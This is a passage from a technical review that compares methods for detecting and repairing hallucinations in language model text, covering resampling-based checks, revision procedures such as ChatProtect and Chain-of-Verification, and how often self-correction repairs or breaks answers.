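$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year, however they were worded, and $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, if they gave ten different years.

Semantic entropy is calculated for the question, not for any one answer, so it is 0.90 whether the draft gives 1955 or 1957. A SelfCheckGPT-style score is calculated for each statement. A draft of 1955 would conflict with four of the ten answers and score 0.4, while a draft of 1957, the right year, would conflict with nine and score 0.9. Semantic entropy doesn't steer the editor away from the right year here, as the SelfCheckGPT-style score would, but it doesn't help the editor find it either.

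Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics) and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. The answers were about a sentence long. GPT-4 labelled each one right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, and the researchers checked a sample of the labels by hand.

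The AUROC averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings and 0.698 for the variant of P(True) that shows the model several of its own answers. The result varied little with the model's size or maker.

Longer text needs more preparation, because a rewritten sentence may be about something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model split each biography into single claims and write, for each claim, six questions that it could answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, giving 18 new answers per claim. The claim's doubt score was the average entropy over the six questions.

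They applied this method to 150 claims, 45 of which they had labelled false themselves, from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people. It had a substantially higher AUROC than either P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. But once the fifth of claims with the highest scores had been removed, the claims left by P(True) were slightly more accurate than those left by this method. With only 45 false claims, such a small difference could easily be chance.

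### Newer tests on open models

Generating eighteen answers per claim takes a lot of computation, and later work has looked for checks that need less. ConFactCheck, which Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) present in *Consistency Is the Key*, uses one answer per key fact. A program marks the names, dates and numbers in a text, and a small model writes a question about each. A language model answers the questions at low temperature, and another model compares the answers with the original. In their example, the text says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022 when asked for the years, and the check flags the years but not the country.

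Facts that pass go through a second test. The program compares the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each point in the new answer. If they are nearly equal, it marks the fact as doubtful even though the answers match.

The table compares this method with the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT, again by area under the precision-recall curve, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text | Llama 3.1 8B: key facts | Llama 3.1 8B: SelfCheckGPT | Qwen 2.5 7B: key facts | Qwen 2.5 7B: SelfCheckGPT |
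|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Google searches | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Answers needing several facts | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Short factual answers | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| GPT-3 biographies | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The key-fact check did better than the older method in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four, so the two are about equally good. Its advantage is that it makes fewer calls to the model, averaging 3.8 instead of 20 on the search questions, although it cut running time by only 25% to 30%.

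Targeting the key facts seems to matter less than you would expect from the design. When Gupta and colleagues had the program pick words at random instead of names and dates, the scores on the question sets changed by 0.02 at most. The second test, on token probabilities, mattered more for Llama, raising the score on short factual answers from 0.56 to 0.66.

The same paper shows that these scores are misleading without base rates. On the questions that need several facts, the check scored 0.74 with both the smallest and the middle-sized model in Microsoft's Phi-3 family. But the smallest model was wrong 69% of the time and the middle-sized one 60%, so the check beat guessing by 0.05 with the smallest model and by 0.14 with the middle-sized one.

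Token probabilities also did well on GPT-3's biographies, but they failed in a test on longer and more varied text. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 200 broad questions from 38 fields to Llama-3-8B. The model's answers contained 2,394 claims that Google results supported and 223 that they contradicted. In a sample with equal numbers of each, neither the probability nor the entropy of the tokens separated true claims from false ones better than guessing. This held whether the researchers averaged over all tokens, took only the least certain ones or looked only at names.

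Their explanation is that a long claim can be worded in many ways, so its probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. This fits the results of the key-fact check, which uses the probabilities of short answers to narrow questions, where the wording can vary less.

Resampling did better on such claims. With 20 resamples, SelfCheckGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1% on the broad questions and 71.9% on biographies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims passed, so guessing scores 50%. But asking the model just once whether the claim was true did at least as well, scoring 69.9% and 72.3%. Training the model on labelled claims gave 76.1% and 78.2%.

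A balanced sample also doesn't show how many false alarms the check would raise in the original text, where only 8.5% of the claims were false. If the check classified 69.1% of both true and false claims correctly, it would flag 154 of the 223 false claims and about 740 of the 2,394 true ones, so about five out of six flagged claims would be true.

Smaller models give weaker results still. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered three sets of 50 questions. The models were wrong on 93% of the questions chosen to provoke common misconceptions, 74% of those taken from Google searches and 2.5% of the multiple-choice school science questions. Agreement among five resamples had an AUROC of 0.638 over all answers. Having the model rate its own answer scored 0.688, but the difference was not statistically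 significant.

Agreement scored 0.93 on the school questions, but that figure is based on only five wrong answers. It scored 0.68 and 0.64 on the other two sets.

Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the reverse of the expected pattern, and the method reached an AUROC of 0.527 only after Cherif reversed its scores. Cherif attributes this to these small models' tendency to repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and to vary their phrasing when they are right. A user checking new text without labels could not have known to reverse the scores. The failure may be specific to very small models or to these questions, because other researchers measured AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.76 for semantic entropy on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters in 2025.

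Larger models don't guarantee better detection. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT with ten resamples on twelve open models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.54 on one benchmark and 0.56 on another, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

This result is weaker evidence about re-checks than it seems, because the models were apparently not checking their own writing. The benchmarks come with labelled answers, half of them true and half false, whichever model is being tested. That may not fully explain the result, since Llama and Qwen did reasonably well on biographies written by GPT-3. The paper's figures also need some caution, because its text places every method between 0.43 and 0.57 on a third benchmark, while its table lists one at 0.78.

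None of these studies scored text from a leading commercial model of 2026. The biographies come from GPT-3 and a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the newer tests use open models, most of them small. We therefore don't know how well the checks would rank a current model's sentences.

### Why true sentences raise alarms

A question can have several true answers. If a biography's next sentence could equally well be about a prize, a marriage or a university post, resamples will differ even if the model can state all three facts correctly. Narrow questions reduce this problem but don't remove it. Gupta and colleagues give "Who was the building named after?" as an example of an ambiguous question. A model could give a true answer to it about the wrong building.

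Answers can also differ in detail. One question in Farquhar and colleagues' test was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Llama 2 answered "1 October 1998" on some attempts and "1998" on others. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the program put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

A looser rule would have prevented this. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as equivalent if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If the first answer in a group is "1998", a program that compares new answers only with that first answer could put both dates in the group, even though they contradict each other. A rule that reduces false alarms may therefore miss more errors.

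The comparing model also makes mistakes. Manakul and colleagues found that weaker models, including a smaller version of GPT-3 and the first LLaMA, could not reliably judge whether a resample supported a sentence. With four resamples per passage, scores from ChatGPT correlated with the human labels at 0.76 and scores from GPT-3 at 0.73. In the longer procedure for biographies, Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors, because some questions missed the obvious point of a claim.

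These causes need different remedies. More resamples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the program treats a date and a year as different answers. A better comparing model could fix that error, but it wouldn't help when the prompt allows several true continuations.

### How far the scores depend on the labels

Many tests of detection methods label answers automatically, and poor labelling can make a method look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, a measure of how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. Researchers often count an answer as false if its ROUGE score is below 0.3.

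In the study, three people judged each of 200 answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. ROUGE caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of its "wrong" labels were correct. A language model used as a judge also caught 96%, and 74% of its "wrong" labels were correct. The sample included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably be more precise on ordinary answers.

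Answer length explains much of the problem. A long answer shares only a small proportion of its words with a short reference, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold for being labelled correct, whether or not they were true. Any detector that gives long answers high scores will therefore appear to find errors. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, without changing the content, raised the measured AUROC on one set of questions from 0.85 to 0.96.

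When the language model supplied the labels instead of ROUGE, the average AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral and stayed at about 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B. Other methods lost far more. Perplexity, which is based on token probabilities, fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in the worst case. (The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, which is relative to the lower score. Relative to the higher score, it is 31%.) The original study's figure of 0.790 for semantic entropy doesn't have this weakness, because its labels came from GPT-4.

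Length still helps identify wrong answers when the labels are better, because wrong answers do tend to be longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, when the models had seen five example answers first, semantic entropy scored 0.773 for Llama and 0.732 for Mistral. Variation in the length of the resamples scored 0.751 for Llama, and their average length scored 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy was therefore better than these length measures by about 0.02, but it needs a second model to compare meanings.

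A label can also cover something other than what the check examines. A model was asked which White House office building was once the State, War, and Navy Building. It correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that the building dated from 1952. It was built between 1871 and 1888. The key-fact check flagged the date, but the label covered only the answer to the question, which was right, so the correct flag counted as a false alarm.

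Many benchmarks, including the one in *The Illusion of Progress*, count refusals such as "I don't know" as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, object that a refusal, unlike a confident error, warns the reader. They asked two models each question in up to 30 wordings and under various settings. They then divided the questions that a model never got right by whether it had expressed uncertainty at least once. They also identified questions that a model got wrong at first but right in some other wording.

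Detection methods gave higher doubt scores to questions whose answers admitted uncertainty than to either kind of confident error. Counting these admissions as errors therefore makes a check look better at finding confident errors than it is. Suppose 40 of 100 wrong answers are admissions of ignorance, and the check flags all of them and half of the 60 confident errors. Its recall is 70% for all wrong answers but 50% for the confident errors, which are the ones that could mislead someone. Of 24 researchers with papers on hallucination who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 said that admissions and confident errors should be kept apart, and four said that they had done so in their own work.

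### From a ranking to a decision

The best-supported conclusion from these tests is that ranking statements by how much resamples disagree places false ones somewhat higher than true ones, at least when a model checks its own text. The AUROC for this ranking is often between 0.64 and 0.79.

A ranking can be clearly better than chance and still do little to make the text more accurate. In Cherif's test, 339 of the 600 answers (56.5%) were wrong. The error rate was 73% among the 75 answers with the least agreement between resamples and 36% among the 75 with the most. Deleting the 75 with the least agreement would remove about 55 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and 54% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

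Doubt scores can't show whether rewriting doubtful answers would work better than deleting them. Finding out requires labelling the text again after the change, as in the ChatProtect study.

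## Before-and-after tests: what happens to text that is changed after a check

Mündler and colleagues ran ChatProtect on 360 short descriptions and compared the texts before and after its changes. Four models from 2023 (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B) each wrote three descriptions of each of 30 subjects, which ranged from Homer Simpson to the 1990–91 Austrian hockey season.

The model that had written a description also wrote its sentences again, while a judging model looked for contradictions and cut the conflicting details.

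### How many contradictions ChatProtect removes

ChatGPT did the judging and editing for all four rows of this table:

| Model that wrote the text | Sentences with a contradiction | F1 for recognising contradictions | Contradictions removed | Uncontradicted sentences afterwards (draft = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.7% | 0.80 | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| ChatGPT | 17.7% | 0.84 | 89.5% | 100.8% |
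| Llama 2 70B | 19.0% | 0.80 | 85.4% | 95.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 22.9% | 0.79 | 82.7% | 95.1% |

GPT-4 contradicted itself least often, but its contradictions were the hardest to remove. Mündler and colleagues found that the differences between the two versions it wrote were often subtle.

Random sampling seems to explain few of the contradictions. When ChatGPT wrote its drafts at temperature 0 instead of 1, the share of sentences flagged as contradictory fell only from 18.3% to 17.4%. The second version was generated at temperature 0 in both cases, so most of the contradictions probably come from the change of prompt.

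The results depend heavily on the judging model. On ChatGPT's texts, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each detected more than 80% of the contradictions, Llama 2 detected 46% and Vicuna 25%. In one case, Vicuna did not flag a contradiction between a birth in Nebraska and a birth in California, partly because both are US states.

The first editing pass removed 69.3% of the contradictions in ChatGPT's texts, and two more passes raised this to 75.8%. Deleting the sentences still in conflict brought the total to 89.5%. When Mündler and colleagues instead deleted every flagged sentence at the start, they removed 94.8% of the contradictions, but this left about a tenth fewer uncontradicted sentences than the draft had.

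ChatGPT's descriptions averaged 259 tokens. For each one, the procedure used about 20,000 tokens for detection (79 times the description's length) and 23,000 for mitigation (90 times). This cost four or five US cents per description at ChatGPT's price at the time.

### Does cutting a contradiction make the text more accurate?

Mündler and colleagues argue that removing the conflicting information from a contradictory pair of sentences "strictly decreases non-factuality". This is correct for the pair, because at least one of the sentences is false. But only the draft sentence is in the text, so if it is true and the second version is false, the edit removes a true detail and corrects no errors.

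In one example from Mündler and colleagues, the edit removed a correct statement. Vicuna wrote, correctly, that the television series *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. Its second version said the series debuted on Netflix in 2011, and the edit kept only the later move to Netflix. The researchers acknowledge that a draft can be right in such cases, and regard the contradiction as a sign of the model's uncertainty.

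Deleting contradictory text can also discard a correct answer. ChatGPT first described the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles and then, correctly, as the fourth. ChatProtect removed the generation and kept the release year.

Cutting statements from a text lowers its error rate if the statements cut are false more often than the text as a whole. For example, if two of ten statements are false, cutting a false one lowers the error rate from 20% to 11%, while cutting a true one raises it to 22%.

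ChatProtect probably meets this condition on average. Annotators judged both versions non-factual in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. If the draft was the true version in half of the other pairs, about 82% of the contradicted drafts were false. That estimate may be too high, because the annotators marked a sentence as non-factual whenever they found no support for it online. They could not resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using online text. About 16% of the pairs ChatGPT flagged in its own texts did not conflict, which put correct details at risk.

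The study's count of "informative facts" doesn't measure accuracy either, because it counts uncontradicted sentences, whether or not they are true. Deleting the fact that *Black Mirror* debuted on Channel 4 could even raise the count. The tests therefore show that ChatProtect makes texts much more consistent with what the model writes on a second attempt, but not how much more accurate the texts become.

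### Rewriting the whole answer

In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions about it, answers them and then rewrites the whole answer. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method with Llama 65B, which had no search engine or other tool.

Re-checking can remove errors from an answer. When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, among others. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago and Boston, and the final list left both out.

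A model can correct itself this way because it may answer narrow questions better than broad ones. When Llama listed people born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

Dhuliawala and colleagues scored the lists against Wikidata and Wikipedia's categories. For biographies they used FactScore, a program that splits a text into facts and has a model check each one against reference text. The table gives the average number of right and wrong items per answer, using the best arrangement for each task. The biography figures are estimates, obtained by multiplying the average number of facts by the average share that FactScore found supported.

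| Task | Right items before | Right items after | Wrong items before | Wrong items after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People born in a city | 0.59 | 0.38 | 2.95 | 0.68 |
| Members of a Wikipedia category | 0.55 | 0.52 | 4.05 | 1.52 |
| Biographies | 9.3 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.5 |

(For the category lists, the paper gives a final precision of 0.22, while these counts imply 0.25.)

The biographies improved most clearly. The share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The revision removed seven or eight unsupported facts for each supported one. Deleting facts at random would have removed more supported facts than unsupported ones.

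On the birthplace lists, the revision removed about 11 wrong names for each correct one. It was less selective than this ratio suggests, because the drafts contained five wrong names for each correct one and random deletion would have matched that ratio. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the loss of correct names relatively small, but the revision removed more than a third of them.

Revision can also add correct information. On questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and when, revision raised precision from 0.40 to 0.50 and recall from 0.38 to 0.46. Deleting answers alone would not have raised recall.

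The gains may be limited to recalling facts. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied the method to programming and story writing. It left correctness and compliance with the instructions largely unchanged.

### The effect of seeing the draft

To test whether a visible draft leads the model to repeat its mistakes, Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the joint arrangement, which shows the draft, with the two-step and factored arrangements, which hide it. Higher scores are better:

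| Task and measure | Draft | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People born in a city, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Members of a category, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not tested | 0.48 |
| Biographies, supported facts | 55.9% | 60.8% | not tested | 63.7% |

Hiding the draft helped on every task, though sometimes only slightly. In the biographies, the factored arrangement left about 0.8 fewer unsupported facts than the joint one, but also about 0.3 fewer supported facts.

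Adding a comparison step made a larger difference, raising the share of supported facts from 63.7% to 71.4%. After answering the questions without the draft, the model compared each answer with the draft in a separate prompt and noted any inconsistencies before rewriting. Since the comparison has to include the draft, the harm seems to come from seeing the draft while answering the questions.

Comparing a draft with the model's answers to test questions can introduce mistakes. In an example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845, and the model answers 1836 when asked when Texas seceded from Mexico. They treat this as an inconsistency that the model should detect, but the dates belong to different events and both are correct. A model that followed the example could remove a true statement.

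Precision also varied with the form of the question. On the category lists, in the factored arrangement, it was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question contains the claim being tested, so the model sees part of the draft again. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true.

In their work on ChatProtect, Mündler and colleagues showed ChatGPT the original sentence and asked it to rephrase it. Only 0.2% of sentences produced a contradiction, compared with 17.7% under their usual prompt. A check based on rephrasing would therefore find almost no contradictions.

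The problem can persist even when the model is given the evidence. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, studied models that describe images, sound and video. One picture showed a person wakeboarding, with no boat in view. When asked to describe it freely, Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model, wrote that the tow rope was attached to a boat. When asked to list separate facts, it wrote that the rope led to an unseen source.

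Zhao and colleagues then had the model revise its captions using feedback it had generated from both the picture and the caption. They compared this with two other forms of feedback. In the first column of the table below, a hallucinated caption is one that mentions an object absent from the picture. The text score measures similarity to captions written by people.

| Procedure | Hallucinated captions | Text score |
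|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.0% | 0.588 |
| Feedback written with the picture and caption together | 8.0% | 0.528 |
| Facts listed separately from the picture and the caption, then written feedback | about 7% | 0.603 |
| Facts listed separately, then claims ranked by risk | 5.0% | 0.643 |

The rise from 7% to 8% is weak evidence that self-correction amplifies hallucinations, because the unrevised captions alone varied by about 0.8 percentage points between runs. The drop in the text score far exceeds its usual variation. At the least, feedback written with the caption in view did not reduce hallucinations and made the captions less like the human ones.

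In the best-performing procedure, which Zhao and colleagues call TIGER, the model lists the facts in the picture before it writes a caption, so the caption cannot influence the list. It later lists the caption's claims without the picture. A program compares the two lists and gives each claim a risk score:

$$r = (1 - s) + \lambda c$$

Here $s$ is how well the facts from the picture support the claim, $c$ is how strongly they conflict with it, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the conflict. The model then repairs only the claims with the highest scores.

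Zhao and colleagues also derive a limit on the total risk $R$ after $T$ rounds of repair:

$$\mathbb{E}[R^{(T)}] \leq (1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)} + \frac{\beta+\xi}{\alpha\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of claims repaired in each round, $\varepsilon$ measures the progress on each repaired claim, $\beta$ is an upper bound on the risk that repairs add elsewhere in the text, and $\xi$ is an upper bound on the effect of facts lost when the model makes its lists. Only the first term shrinks with each round. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\beta + \xi = 0.1$, the bound never falls below 1.0, and doubling $\beta + \xi$ doubles this minimum. The theorem concerns the program's own risk scores, so it does not guarantee any particular number of true or false statements.

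TIGER also reduced the share of hallucinated captions by 38% to 67% on more recent commercial models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. With five rounds of repair, it used 12 model calls per picture instead of one and took about five times as long as writing a single caption.

### Pointing to a false sentence or a false fact

A reviser needs to know specifically what is wrong. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues tested how much such detail helps, using the GPT-3 biographies from the original SelfCheckGPT test. Llama 3.1 70B extracted 5,488 facts as triples and checked each one against the resamples. There were nearly three facts per sentence, so a sentence-level warning often leaves the reviser to guess which fact is wrong.

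GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one that wrote the biographies, then revised each text three times. It received no hints the first time, a list of doubtful sentences the second and a list of doubtful facts the third. GPT-4o also judged the results against the real Wikipedia biography.

| Information given to the reviser | Factual sentences | Non-factual sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% | 4% |
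| Doubtful sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Doubtful facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Sawczyn and colleagues report these gains as 10.6% for sentences and 35.5% for facts. These are relative increases, equal to about 2 and 8 percentage points. Naming the doubtful facts was clearly more effective, but almost two thirds of the sentences were still non-factual.

The study also measures the gains against a revision without hints and gives no GPT-4o score for GPT-3's original biographies, so it is unclear whether any of the revisions improved on them. Human annotators had rated 27% of the original sentences accurate, but their standards may differ from GPT-4o's. Sawczyn and colleagues also chose the thresholds for "doubtful" that worked best on these same biographies, which probably makes both kinds of hint look somewhat better than they would on new text.

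### Deleting, rewriting or being less specific

A model can also make a doubtful detail vaguer. If it is unsure of the day the aviator Amelia Earhart was born, it can give only the year. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, compared this approach with deletion and several kinds of revision.

The procedure splits a text into single claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For each claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes progressively less specific versions and rates its confidence in those too. The procedure keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new text. The procedure relies on the model's stated confidence rather than on resamples, but anyone using a self-consistency re-check must also decide what to do with doubtful claims.

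To compare vaguer wording with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed a measure of how much information a claim contains. They used

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |E_c|}{\log |E|}$$

where $|E|$ is the number of entities of the relevant kind in Wikidata and $|E_c|$ is the number that fit the claim. Wikidata had 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing London with England keeps about 70% of the information, while deletion keeps none.

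The study tested five models, including GPT-5.2, on biographies and on questions about 38 other subjects. A program searched Wikipedia for support for each claim and counted the claim as wrong if it found none. For each method, the study plotted the share of wrong claims against the information retained and measured the area under the curve, where a smaller area is better. Vaguer wording gave a smaller area than deletion for every model on both sets of questions. The area was 20.7% smaller on average for biographies and 13.2% smaller for the other subjects. The reduction for GPT-5.2 on biographies was 35.6%.

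Much of this benefit came from working claim by claim. The results were almost as good when the model freely revised each doubtful claim, without writing an ordered series of vaguer versions. The full procedure reduced the area by a further 7% to 8% on average, but did very slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons.

Revising whole answers worked less well than the procedure Goren and colleagues developed. When they compared methods at the same level of retained information, Chain-of-Verification had a higher share of wrong claims than their procedure, by 15.6 percentage points on biographies and 20.6 on the other subjects. With GPT-5.2, the gaps were 20.7 and 39.6 points. Telling a model to revise its whole answer by removing or softening uncertain claims produced average gaps of 11.2 and 4.5 points. A second revision widened them to 20.2 and 17.7 points.

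These gaps are between methods, so they don't show that the revised texts were worse than the drafts. But some revised texts contained more information than the drafts, so the models had added claims during a step meant to make the text more reliable.

Deletion looked better in a test on answers based on documents. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 916 answers that a trained detector had flagged as containing unsupported content. A second model compared each of their 7,926 claims with the source document and marked 3,014 as doubtful. The researchers then tried three repairs:

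- **Deletion** removed each doubtful claim.
- **Substitution** put a matching passage from the source in its place, or deleted the claim if no passage was suitable.
- **Rewriting** had a model reword the claim, with substitution and deletion as fallbacks.

One answer included the claim that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source included the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting reduced it to "She could face 15 years in prison."

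Three models judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported:

| Measure | Unchanged | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims retained | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Faulty answers, according to Qwen | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Faulty answers, according to Llama | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Faulty answers, according to Gemma | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

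All three judges put deletion first. But a single unsupported claim makes a whole answer faulty, so shorter answers have an advantage. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If each of an answer's $n$ claims is unsupported with the same independent probability $p$, the answer is faulty with probability

$$P(\text{faulty}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

The unchanged answers had 8.7 claims on average, and the repaired ones had 5.4 after deletion, 6.2 after substitution and 6.9 after rewriting. Solving for $p$ with Qwen's figures gives about 27% before repair and 14% after any of the three repairs. With Llama's figures, $p$ falls from 25% to 18% after deletion and 16% after rewriting. These estimates are approximate because real errors are not independent and answers vary in length. They suggest that deletion's advantage over rewriting comes mostly from leaving fewer claims, and that those claims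 are no more reliable than the ones left by rewriting.

Deletion leaves the fewest errors in total, but softening or rewriting a claim can preserve more information at a similar error rate. This would reconcile the finding on deletion with the result of Goren and colleagues, who compared methods at equal amounts of information.

Retained text is not always useful. In one answer, the repair replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence from the source about its "scattered and overwhelming" menu. The new sentence was accurate but out of place, and it still counted as retained content. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not ask people which repaired answers they preferred. When Goren and colleagues compared their vaguer answers with the originals, human and model judges generally preferred the vaguer ones.

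All three repairs also changed many answers that needed no repair. Human annotators had found no unsupported content in 176 of the 916 answers, but the procedure edited 83.5% of those 176. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited. This happened because the model that compared claims with the source wrongly flagged many supported claims. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims, but only 40% of the claims it flagged were unsupported.

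The judges were also unreliable. Before any repair, Qwen marked 74% of the clean answers as faulty, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%. The ranking of the three repairs is therefore better established than the size of any improvement.

### Outside evidence and new errors

Some of these checks use outside evidence, which a self-consistency check does not have. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Varshney, Yao and colleagues, 2023) checks a text while the model is still writing it, because an error in one sentence can lead to another in the next. The program picks out phrases to which the model gave low probability, has a model write a question about each, and answers the question with information retrieved from outside. If a phrase turns out to be wrong, the model repairs it before continuing. Since the program relies on retrieved text to judge the phrases, a successful repair is not evidence that the model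 could have made the same correction alone.

Even where the check has no outside evidence, researchers usually need some to score the result:

| Study | Evidence available to the check | How the researchers scored the changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Mündler and colleagues | None | Contradictions when the model writes the sentences again |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | None | Reference lists and answers; a model with reference text |
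| Sawczyn and colleagues | None | GPT-4o with the Wikipedia biography |
| Goren and colleagues | None | A program that searches Wikipedia |
| Mulakkayala and colleagues | The source document | Three models with the source document |
| Zhao and colleagues | The image, sound or video | Mainly known objects and events, and reference captions |

None of the six studies separately reports how often its revisions introduced errors. Dhuliawala and colleagues come closest by counting right and wrong items, but their counts are net figures that do not separate the errors a revision removed from those it added.

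Some procedures try to stop new errors before they enter the text. Mulakkayala and colleagues rejected a rewritten claim if it contained a number, date or name absent from the source, or if it failed a second comparison with the source. Of 1,686 proposed rewrites, 913 passed. The other 773 failed the same kind of check that had prompted the rewriting, though not all of them were wrong, since the comparing model raised many false alarms.

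ChatProtect limits new errors by telling the editing model to use only information from the original sentence. This makes the model less likely to add new facts, though removing text can still change the meaning of what remains. Chain-of-Verification has no such restriction, so it can supply a missing answer or invent one.

To count new errors directly, someone would have to match every statement in the revised text with one in the draft and check both. This is laborious for a biography, because a revision can merge, split or reorder statements. Counting is much easier when each item is a question with one known answer.

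## Tests with known answers: how often a second pass repairs or breaks an answer

When every question has one known answer, a program can compare the first and revised answers with the answer key and count exactly how many the second pass repaired or broke. The harm rate and recovery rate are calculated from these counts.

Tests with known answers leave out much of what a second pass can do to a longer text, such as deleting a doubtful detail, making it vaguer or adding a new false statement next to it. The number of answer options also affects the repair rate. Suppose a model changes 10% of its answers at random. On yes-or-no questions, it breaks 10% of its right answers and repairs 10% of its wrong ones. On questions with five options, it still breaks 10% of the right answers but repairs only 2.5% of the wrong ones, because three of every four changes to a wrong answer lead to another wrong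 option.

### Revision with and without the answer key

Early studies of self-correction reported large gains on questions with known answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that some of these studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. They ran the same tests with and without the key. In each round, the model reviewed its previous answer for problems and then answered again. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA (questions that require several facts).

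| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | One revision without the key | Two revisions without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
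| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the harm rate is zero by design, so even random guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that made two random guesses among the four untried options would repair half of the wrong answers. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

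When GPT-3.5 rechecked its CommonSenseQA answers without the answer key, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%, so it must have broken at least about half of its right answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so a request to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its answers, and its changes broke slightly more than they repaired.

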